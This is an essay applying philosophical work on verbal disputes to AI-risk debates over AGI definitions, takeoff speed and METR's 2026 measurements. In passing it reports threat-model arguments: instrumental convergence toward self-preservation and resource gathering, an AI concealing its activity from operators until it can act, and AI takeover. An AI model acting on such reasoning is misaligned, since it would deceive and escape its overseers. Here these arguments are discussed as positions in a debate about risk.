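# Verbal Disputes and Substantive Disagreements in Public Arguments about AI Risk

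## When is a disagreement only about words?

A verbal dispute is one that exists, wholly or partly, because the parties use a word in different senses. Public arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity contain many of them. Suppose one engineer says that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has already arrived, and another says it is nowhere near. The first means software that does as well as an educated adult on most tasks a person can do at a keyboard. The second means software that could start any job knowing nothing about it and learn it the way a new employee does. AGI has no agreed definition, so neither engineer is misusing the term, and both could be right. They might even agree on everything that today's systems can and cannot do.

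The wider argument is about much more than a label. Advocates (here, people who argue that AI poses an existential risk) hold that companies may build systems far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. They say the result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many add that almost any final goal would give a system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, a thesis they call instrumental convergence. Skeptics reject different parts of this argument. Some doubt that "far more capable at nearly all mental tasks" describes anything that could exist. Some expect such machines much later, or expect them to spread slowly enough for ordinary engineering and law to cope. Others think a machine has no drives unless someone builds them in. Most of the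 key nouns in these claims have more than one meaning, so readers need a way to find the substantive disagreements, which are the ones that remain when both sides restate their views without the disputed word.

### The man, the tree and the squirrel

The standard example of a purely verbal dispute comes from the philosopher William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk. A man walks quickly round the tree, but the squirrel moves too, keeping the trunk between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to its east, then south, then west, then north again, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. James wrote that once this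 distinction is made, "there is no occasion for any farther dispute."

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), turned this into a general account. Two people have a verbal dispute over a sentence when they disagree, perhaps without noticing, about the meaning of some term in it, and their dispute over the sentence arises wholly from that disagreement. On this account, whether a dispute is verbal depends on the particular people having it. Two onlookers who agree that the man went round some animal, but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, can argue over the same sentence and be having a factual dispute. So whether "Is AGI near?" is a verbal question depends on who is arguing about it.

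Chalmers also allows for partly verbal disputes, in which the parties mean different things by a word but also disagree about the world. He thinks such disputes are everywhere in philosophy, in debates over almost every question of the form "What is X?"

A dispute can be verbal even when one side denies what the other asserts. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, repeats an example by Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people are alive. Guido, a German, says there are far fewer, because hethinks the English word "billion" means a million million, as "Billion" does in German. Guido intends to use the English word, so by ordinary standards he has contradicted Fozzy's true statement. Yet they don't disagree about how many people there are. Chalmers's wording covers this case, since Guido has a false belief about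 what "billion" means, but a simpler definition that required the two sides to assert different propositions would not.

Cohnitz still objects to that wording because it requires speakers to hold at least tacit beliefs about what their words mean, and small children can talk before they can form beliefs about words. The philosopher Inga Vermeulen objects that accounts like Chalmers's start from the meaning of the disputed sentence, which brings in a lot of theory and still misses some cases. She starts instead from speaker's meaning, which is what each person intends to convey by the sentence. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, takes the same view and states two conditions on which she finds wide agreement. In a merely verbal dispute, the parties have no relevant disagreement about the subject, and they use at least one key expression differently.

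Knoll also separates merely verbal disputes from idle questions, a distinction that is more useful for arguments about AI. The question "Is the pope a bachelor?" seems idle because "bachelor" could just as well mean an unmarried man or an unmarried man who is free to marry, and the answer depends on which meaning is chosen. But if Ada knows that the pope is unmarried and Bertie believes he has a wife, Knoll counts their dispute as real, even though they argue over whether he is a bachelor. "Has AGI arrived?" may be just as idle, but two people may still be using it to disagree about something that matters, and the only way to find out is to ask them what they meant.

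### Banning the word

Asking people what they mean works badly in practice, because most people can't define their own words very well. Chalmers's alternative is the method of elimination, which he lays out as a short procedure in a set of lecture slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Ban the disputed word. To save time, ban its undisputed synonyms too.
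2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, and not just because of some other ambiguous word.
3. Check that settling the new sentence would at least partly settle the old dispute.

If the parties find such a sentence, their dispute is substantive, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was verbal, with one exception for very basic words. If the new sentence also seems to contain an ambiguous word, they ban that word and repeat the test. Chalmers notes that people who agree on what "killed" means can still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy, whereas people who agree on what "planet" means will agree about whether Pluto is one.

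The third step is easy to skip, but it is important because most of the things two people disagree about have nothing to do with the argument they are having. Chalmers suggests checking that if the parties came to agree that the new sentence is true, they would also agree that the old one is true, and that if they came to agree that the new one is false, they would also agree that the old one is false. This is very similar to looking for what people who write about AI risk call a crux, which is a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. A sentence that passes Chalmers's check is a crux for both sides, and people using the conversation technique called double crux look for such a sentence.

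Chalmers doesn't count a further disagreement as evidence that a dispute is substantive if resolving it would settle the dispute only by determining how to use a word. For example, two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet might also disagree about whether astronomers should define their terms for the convenience of science. Resolving the second disagreement could well settle the first, but only by determining how they should use the word "planet".

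For questions of the form "What is X?" Chalmers recommends a variant, the subscript gambit, which splits the word into numbered senses. Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and stop using the plain word. They may still disagree, for instance about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. Or they may agree that freedom₁ brings a weaker kind of responsibility, that freedom₂ would be very valuable if anyone had it, and so on for every other claim about the two, in which case they only ever disagreed about a word. Chalmers doesn't see what difference it would make if one of the two were *really* freedom, as somebody usually insists. There are facts about how a community uses the word, which linguists and sociologists can collect.

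The engineers at lunch could do the same, using AGI₁ and AGI₂ for their two senses of "AGI". They might agree that AGI₁ is here and AGI₂ isn't, but one might still think that AGI₁ can already run a company without staff, while the other thinks it is nowhere near able to. Their original dispute was then partly verbal, but their disagreement about what AGI₁ can do is substantive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates, published much the same idea three years before Chalmers in a blog post, *Taboo Your Words* (2008). The name comes from a party game in which a player has to get a partner to guess a word such as "baseball" without saying "bat", "hit" or "pitch". In the post, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. If they can't use the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree makes acoustic vibrations and Barry has to say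 that it causes no auditory experiences, and these claims are compatible. But if one of them expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and the other expects him to live, rewording won't resolve the disagreement, because they anticipate different events.

Yudkowsky also applies the method to agreement. If someone asks a group of futurists whether there will be artificial intelligence in thirty years, he writes, perhaps half will say yes and congratulate one another on their consensus. But if they have to describe what they expect to see without using "artificial intelligence", "computers" or "think", they may turn out to disagree quite a lot. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. It deserves more attention than it gets, since a camp may seem united only because nobody has asked its members what they mean.

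The two versions differ in what people may say after the ban. Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one, and wants people to describe what can be observed from outside and the mechanisms inside. Chalmers's numbered senses are new words, but they do no harm as long as someone has spelled out what each one stands for. "AGI₂" without a description is no clearer than "AGI". The two versions differ more over words that nobody can describe in simpler terms.

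### Where the vocabulary runs out

Suppose two people disagree about whether mice are conscious, and we ban the word "conscious". They can still ask whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. These are the same question, so we ban those phrases too. If the two people agree on everything about the mouse's brain and behaviour, they now have no way to state their disagreement, so by the rule their dispute is verbal. Chalmers thinks it is substantive and that they have only run out of words. He calls a substantive dispute that nobody can restate in more basic terms a bedrock dispute. Moral disputes are his other main example. A follower of Kant and someone who judges acts by their consequences can agree on every nonmoral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. If "right" is banned they can say "ought", but if "ought" is banned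 too, they have no more basic term to use.

People could use this as an excuse never to give up a favourite word, and Chalmers says they may appeal to bedrock only rarely. If two people agree on everything else about an object but disagree about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". He grants that it is hard to say which concepts are bedrock, though he counts consciousness as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, as Chalmers reports, argues that once people have settled what a mind does, any further question about its consciousness is empty. *Taboo Your Words* makes no exception for bedrock concepts, so people who followed its instructions exactly in the mouse case would agree on the observables and mechanisms and apparently have nothing left to argue about. Two careful people can therefore apply nearly the same test to the same dispute and reach opposite verdicts, which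 is a serious limit on the method, though it affects only a few words.

Cohnitz thinks the exception is too generous to philosophers, since they nearly always argue about fundamental notions. He takes up a case from Chalmers's earlier work. Humans look at a table with two apples on it and count two objects. Martians count three, because they treat the pair of apples as a further object. One could introduce "h-objects" for the human count and "m-objects" for the Martian one. But if each side has its own basic concept of existence, the humans will go on insisting that m-objects don't really exist, and no new terminology will end the dispute. Cohnitz thinks the two sides are still talking past each other. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, whereas a shallow one disappears when somebody draws the right distinction. If he is right, running out of simpler words doesn't show whether a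 dispute is verbal or substantive. Chalmers comes fairly close to conceding this, since he says that at that point one has to determine by other means whether the dispute was substantive.

### Arguing about what a word should mean

Arguments about a word can still matter. Courts have to decide what counts as murder, and Chalmers notes that a community may change its whole attitude to an act once it calls the act "torture" or "terrorism". He reads the dispute over Pluto as another such argument, about how astronomers ought to use "planet".

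Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how such arguments work. Oscar and Callie are cooking for a party and have both tasted the chili. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They have different thresholds in mind, and each statement is true given the speaker's own threshold. They still disagree, because Oscar thinks the two of them should use "spicy" to cover this chili, and Callie thinks they should not. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, an argument about how people ought to use a word in which the speakers usually use the word without saying how it ought to be used. It differs from an argument about how people actually use a word, such as whether the locals would call a man of a certain height "tall". It also shows that two people can really disagree without meaning the same thing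 by a word, which many philosophers had assumed they could not.

*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, a later paper by Plunkett and Sundell (2023), discusses why people argue over how to use a word. In one example, two partners in a restaurant are deciding how to describe the chili on the menu. The label will affect who comes in and what they order, so the partners have good reason to agree. In another, two speakers on sports radio argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat belongs on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. One thinks that horses can be athletes and the other doesn't. They may have little hope of converting each other and be talking mainly to the listeners, perhaps because they care about how people treat animals or which kinds of excellence people honour. Plunkett and Sundell also list other motives, such as winning a political campaign, showing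 which group one belongs to, browbeating an opponent, and promoting a view about what people should do without admitting it. The speakers often don't know that they are negotiating over a word, and may flatly deny it. Public debates about AI are more like the radio argument than the restaurant one, because they have large audiences and little chance of converting anyone on stage.

Not every dispute about values should be explained this way. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values, and that a full account of such disputes needs stronger commitments about value. Her objection is a good reason to separate "what should we call this?" from "what should we care about?", even when the same people are arguing about both.

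### Four ways it can come out

When people stop using the disputed word and look at what disagreement remains, they can find that they differ over what the word means, over facts or forecasts, over values, or over which definition to adopt. An invented example can show all four. Ana and Ben sit on a town council, and a company has offered the town an AI system to run its water network. Ana says the system is safe, and Ben says it isn't. The town clerk forbids them to use the word "safe".

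It may turn out that Ana meant the system had passed every test the regulator requires, while Ben meant that no fault in it could ever cut off the water. Since Ben knows it passed the tests and Ana knows a fault could cut off the water, they have nothing left to disagree about, and they vote the same way.

The clerk could instead ask Ana and Ben how likely the system is to leave some district without water for a full day in the next five years. Ana says one in a thousand and Ben says one in ten. Each would vote the other way if they believed the other's number, so this question is a crux for both. Their answers are forecasts, so evidence can change them. They can look at records from other towns, or run the system for a year in one small district.

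Suppose both say one in a hundred and agree on how much money the system would save. Ana thinks this is a fair trade. Ben thinks a council should not take that chance with the water of people who never agreed to it. Records from other towns would not settle this, since Ana and Ben already expect the same things to happen. If the clerk keeps asking why, they may end up disagreeing only about what a council ought to do, which is where Chalmers would expect them to reach bedrock.

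In the fourth case, a bylaw allows the town to buy only "safe" systems, but nobody has defined the word. Ana wants the council to count any system that has passed the regulator's tests. Ben wants a stricter standard, perhaps because he is thinking about the next company. The clerk's ban on the word can't settle this, because the word is in the bylaw and the purchase depends on it. Ana and Ben will probably argue from facts and values, but the council still has to choose a definition.

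Ana and Ben could easily have all four arguments in the same evening. If so, it makes sense to start with what their words mean. If the clerk had only asked each of them how likely the system was to prove unsafe, Ana's one in a thousand and Ben's one in ten might have been estimates for different events.

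## Did the people who argued about "takeoff" mean the same thing by it?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect such a period have argued since 2008 about whether it will be "fast" or "slow", and much of what they recommend depends on the answer. If it is slow, governments and companies will have warning and can try out safeguards on weaker systems, whereas a fast takeoff would require safeguards to be ready before anyone has a machine to try them on. But people have used "fast" and "slow" for at least four different quantities, and some of the best-known arguments about takeoff are partly about which quantity to look at.

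### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had the first long public exchange about takeoff in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Many people would improve many technologies over decades, each building on the last, and nobody could say exactly when it happened. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own help would make it superintelligent within a few hours or a few years, depending on when one started counting.

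Hanson's gradual future would still be fast by ordinary standards. He had argued that the shifts to farming and then to industry each sped up economic growth enormously, and that another shift of that size could make the world economy double every few weeks or months. He thought uploads, human brains copied into computers, would cause this shift.

Hanson mainly objected to the idea that one project could do it alone. In a December 2008 post, he rejected the claim that a single AI grows, within about a week, from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this would take some sixty doublings of its ability, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky thought such growth was possible because a machine that can redesign itself also gets better at redesigning, and can do so without trading with anybody. Hanson thought useful ability is made up of many small tools and pieces of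 knowledge, which firms buy, sell and copy. He therefore expected a leader's advantage to keep spreading to others, and the rest of the economy to grow along with the leader.

So the two men were arguing about how quickly AI would improve and also about who would have it. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. If the world economy doubled every month and thousands of firms shared in the growth, the change would be very fast, but no single project would be in charge of it. One government could also pull ahead of everyone else slowly, over twenty years.

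### Christiano's four-year test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side with his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He gave a testable definition: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Output now grows a little under 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging more than six times the present rate.

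According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he argued that if somebody can build an impressive machine this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and that the slightly worse one would still be worth a lot of money. He also thought most technologies had developed this way, but he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

One section of the post is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano argued that he and his opponents disagreed about what happens before superintelligence. If weaker systems are already transforming the economy by the time it arrives, AI has had a larger impact, sooner.

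In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the post line by line in a chat channel. In the published log of his discussion with Christiano, he calls that way of putting it "disingenuous". He says that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021. The effects come "earlier" only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, which depends on what one believes about how thinking ability grows. In the graph he considers correct, the "slow" line starts to climb a little before the "fast" one peaks, and reaches the top after it.

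Yudkowsky also rejected the forecast that Christiano had attributed to his side, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everybody within seconds, so nobody would ever measure a year of 3,000% growth. He accepted the four-year test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as output doubling within a year. On that reading, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, and he called the point "massively overdetermined".

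That is a real disagreement about the future, and most of the log is about the reasons for it. Yudkowsky grants that a slightly worse machine always comes first, but he denies that its effect is only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that flew at a fifth of its speed. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, whereas one that can hide everything can act. Regulators could keep useful AI off the roads and out of clinics for years, but they can't delay an AI that acts without their permission.

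Yudkowsky's favourite example is the chimpanzee, which by his estimate has at least 95% of the brain technology of a human but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimps for technology or science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both may have been possible but never made. AI companies are looking for such changes and would make them as soon as they found them. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to a chimp's design still produced an animal that could master a huge range of new subjects at once, so AI developers might come across a change like that too. Astral Codex Ten argues that Christiano did enough to show that nobody should put much weight on the chimps. That seems right, but it only removes a reason for expecting a jump and doesn't show that progress will be smooth.

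### When "slow" is ahead

The complaint about "slower means faster" persisted. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) says that for a long time he took "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. Christiano's followers meant something closer to "smooth". Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because people would be using AI to improve AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff they would hardly do so until near the end. He proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time.

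Suppose AI ability could be measured on a single scale, where 10 is roughly human and 1,000 is superintelligence. In the smooth world, ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. In the sharp world, it also starts at 1 but doubles only every four years, until somebody finds a missing idea and ability passes 10,000 within a week. Nobody knows when the idea will be found, so the table gives two versions of the sharp world.

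| Year | Smooth | Sharp, idea found in year 8 | Sharp, idea found in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 128 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 256 | over 10,000 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | over 10,000 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 4,096 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

After year 0 the smooth world is ahead at every date until the jump, and by year 7 it is ahead by a factor of almost forty, which is what Christiano had in mind. If somebody finds the missing idea in year 8, the sharp world has superintelligence two years before the smooth one, as in Yudkowsky's graph. If nobody finds it until year 12, the smooth world gets there two years earlier, as Raemon expects. Each curve has the same shape in both cases, so whether "slow" means "later" depends entirely on the date of the jump, which the words "slow" and "fast" don't specify.

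The smooth world passes human level a little after year 3 and then takes more than six years to reach superintelligence. The sharp world makes the same transition in a week. So "slow" also describes how long the transition takes, and a person could reasonably use the word for that alone. One reader replied to Raemon that he had always taken "fast" to mean the slope of the curve.

### Four quantities

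It helps to give each thing its own name.

- **Start date:** when AI reaches roughly human ability. Forecasts of this are what people usually call timelines.
- **Duration:** how long it takes to get from there to superintelligence.
- **Smoothness:** whether weaker systems with nearly as large an effect come first, or ability jumps with little warning.
- **Concentration:** how far ahead of everyone else the leading project gets.

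Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about duration and concentration. Christiano's test is mainly about smoothness, but it also involves duration because it requires four whole years. Raemon first heard "slow" as a claim about dates. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) says the classic definition is the time from AGI to superintelligence, which is duration, but she finds both end points "very slippery". She would rather ask how many years of progress at the old human pace would happen in each calendar year, in fields like batteries and robotics, once AI did all the intellectual work. She also suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon and then a very long wait before it transforms the physical world, so someone who asked them only about timelines would mistake them for advocates.

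The mixture of meanings has affected strategy too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest of four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. He distinguished start date from speed, arguing that an early start would leave less unused computing power for a new system to exploit and so make the takeoff slower. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders tried to state this case as well as they could, but had to guess that by "slow" Altman meant "slow and continuous". One commenter objected to their graph, arguing that a slow takeoff implies shorter timelines because people already have AI tools that speed up research. Another said that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because it depends mostly on the technology. If that is right, a company that starts early to get a slow takeoff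 might not make the takeoff any slower.

### Banning the word

Now apply the method of elimination. Nobody may say "takeoff", "slow", "fast" or "gradual".

Reworded, Christiano's heading is roughly that if two worlds get superintelligence in the same year, the one with useful weaker AI beforehand will have changed more by any earlier date. Yudkowsky's complaint is that people who expect useful weaker AI beforehand mostly expect the big changes later than he does. Both claims can be true, because Christiano holds the year of superintelligence fixed, while Yudkowsky counts from 2021. The part of the quarrel that made Yudkowsky angriest was therefore verbal.

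Three disagreements are left.

1. World output will double over some four-year period before any AI exists that could overpower everyone else.
2. A small improvement in the design of an AI will usually produce only a small improvement in what it can do, and a small change in its effect on the world.
3. One project could become stronger than the rest of the world put together before the others could catch up.

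Christiano said the four-year doubling would probably happen, and Yudkowsky said it almost certainly would not. They differed over the sentence about small improvements, which assumes that ability grows smoothly and that its effects grow smoothly with it. Yudkowsky thinks both assumptions can fail, because a new idea can produce a leap in ability, and regulation or an AI's own caution can hold back the effects of even smooth growth until they arrive all at once. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the third sentence. Christiano's test doesn't settle that disagreement, because output could double in four years even if one company owned nearly all of the growth.

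All three sentences are about facts or forecasts, so in principle evidence could settle them, but it may come late. If Yudkowsky is right, the growth figures will look ordinary until the end, just as they would if a skeptic is right that AI will never amount to much. Only Christiano's forecast would show up in those figures several years ahead.

### A bet on mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would resolve sooner. In late 2021 they staked reputation on whether, by the end of 2025, an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Yudkowsky gave it a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it under 8%.

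In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the score needed for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, though he too had thought this result unlikely.

If we take the forecasts as 16% and 8%, the event was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, which is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano began with a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, or odds of 1 to 2, and doubling those gives even odds. So if the two forecasts followed from the two theories of takeoff, losing the bet should have raised Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff from a third to a half.

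The bet was about when one ability would reach one level. An AI could have reached gold by steady improvement or by a leap, and the bet would have paid out the same either way. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, at the silver level, taking up to three days over some of the problems. Christiano's theory would lead one to expect a somewhat worse version like this a year earlier. Two companies then reached gold within days of each other, which does not suggest that one project was leaving the rest behind. The bet did show that Christiano had expected progress in mathematics to be slower than it was, but it is little evidence for or against any of the three sentences above.

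### Is world output the right thing to measure?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, thinks world output is a poor measure of takeoff, however carefully one defines the intervals. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. AI could bring that about before growth picks up, because growth depends on building factories, replacing old firms and making AI cheap enough to do millions of ordinary jobs. Gaining political or military power might take only one very clever system that costs a million dollars a day to run.

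He gives the example of European powers, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. It would already have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this, yet world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really accelerate until around 1850.

He also describes two futures in which the four-year test gives what he considers the wrong answer. In the first, which counts as fast under the test, everybody can see powerful AI coming for years, with plenty of small accidents to learn from, but new products take so long to spread that growth then jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. In the second, which counts as slow, a government buys up the country's computing centres and suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It quickly neutralizes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform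 the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

Kokotajlo would define a slower takeoff by the features people hope it would have, such as small failures that serve as warnings, several competing projects, and widespread alarm before the crucial period. He admits that this definition is less precise but says the loss is worth it. His argument is about how to use a word, and it is a good one if the word is going to guide policy. But his list puts concentration and smoothness back together under one name, and two people could easily agree that a takeoff was "slow" while looking at different items on the list. Reporting each quantity separately seems safer.

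### What METR measured in 2026

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published two sets of results that people on all sides of this argument have cited.

One of them updates METR's time horizons. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each AI system that predicts its chance of success from that length. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. For the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on the original plot doubled every four months and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.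 Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) had put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 before that.

These figures mainly affect the estimated start date, moving it earlier. They are fairly solid for software tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. It is less clear how far the figures apply outside software. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google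 on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google.

Horizons on the same graph have kept doubling without any enormous leap, but whether that means progress is smooth depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each step multiplies the horizon by ten. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks in general can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so a small step in score might be a large gain in ability or almost none. Nobody has a real scale like the invented one in the table above,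 with its values of 10 and 1,000.

The other result concerns Anthropic, which let METR's staff study its internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

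Doubling the overall pace takes more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this report, calculates how much more. She treats AI ability as the product of algorithms and computing power. Growth in computing power hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so effective labour must have risen four to nine times. She raises this to roughly tenfold because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

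For takeoff, the important question is whether this feeds on itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions a reader might draw. The first is that AI will soon do all AI research. This concerns when takeoff starts, and he moved strongly towards it. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until there is superintelligence. This concerns how long takeoff lasts, and he moved only moderately towards it. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still limit progress later. He thinks it "could go either way".

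The forecast in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) depends heavily on how quickly AI learns to judge whether a higher test score reflects a real improvement. If AI learns this as fast as it learns other kinds of research judgment, the model predicts that it will surpass the top experts in June 2027. If it learns six times more slowly, the model predicts February 2029. We can't tell from METR's measurements which assumption is closer to the truth, because they mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

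People also argued a little about how smooth the progress in the Anthropic data was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single step up when the model called Mythos arrived, with no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the same points quite well. There are so few points that either interpretation is possible.

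There is very little evidence about concentration, because METR looked inside only one company. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That could suggest Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR offers more ordinary explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Somebody would need the same access to Anthropic's rivals to learn whether one project is increasing its lead over the others.

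Christiano has become much more alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 interview he said very rapid progress could come very soon and AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and that he called for a pause. This needn't contradict what he wrote in 2018, because a takeoff can start early and still be smooth. But world output has not yet doubled in any four-year period, so if it doubled within the next year, that would be a fast takeoff by his own test.

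## If "general intelligence" does not exist, does the danger go away?

The people who argued about takeoff assumed that machines could come to outdo humans at nearly everything, and disagreed about how that would happen. Some skeptics raise a more basic objection, that nothing has general intelligence, not even humans, so it makes no sense to fear a machine with more of it.

### "Largely one of vocabulary"

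Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was about to leave Meta, made this objection on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people are specialists who merely feel general. He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because a brain doesn't have the memory to search through enough lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat, but wrote that a brain with enough time, memory and data could in theory learn anything computable. He added that it was amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented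 chess at all. LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary".

He supported his side with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, a visual task is a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of fibres. There are 2 to the power of a million patterns, and the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of that number. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe the whole brain, so brains can carry out at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different rules. An optic nerve with only 52 fibres would already allow more rules than that, because it would have 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, patterns, and the number of rules would be 2 to that power. With a million fibres, the share of rules that any brain could carry out is practically zero.

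Without the words "general" and "intelligence", Hassabis's claim is that a brain with unlimited time, memory and data could learn any computable task. LeCun's is that real brains, with the limits they have, can do only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks well. These claims can both be true, and each man more or less granted the other's. Hassabis had conceded the need to specialize, and LeCun conceded that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could compute whatever a computer can. So LeCun's diagnosis holds for the question they were arguing about.

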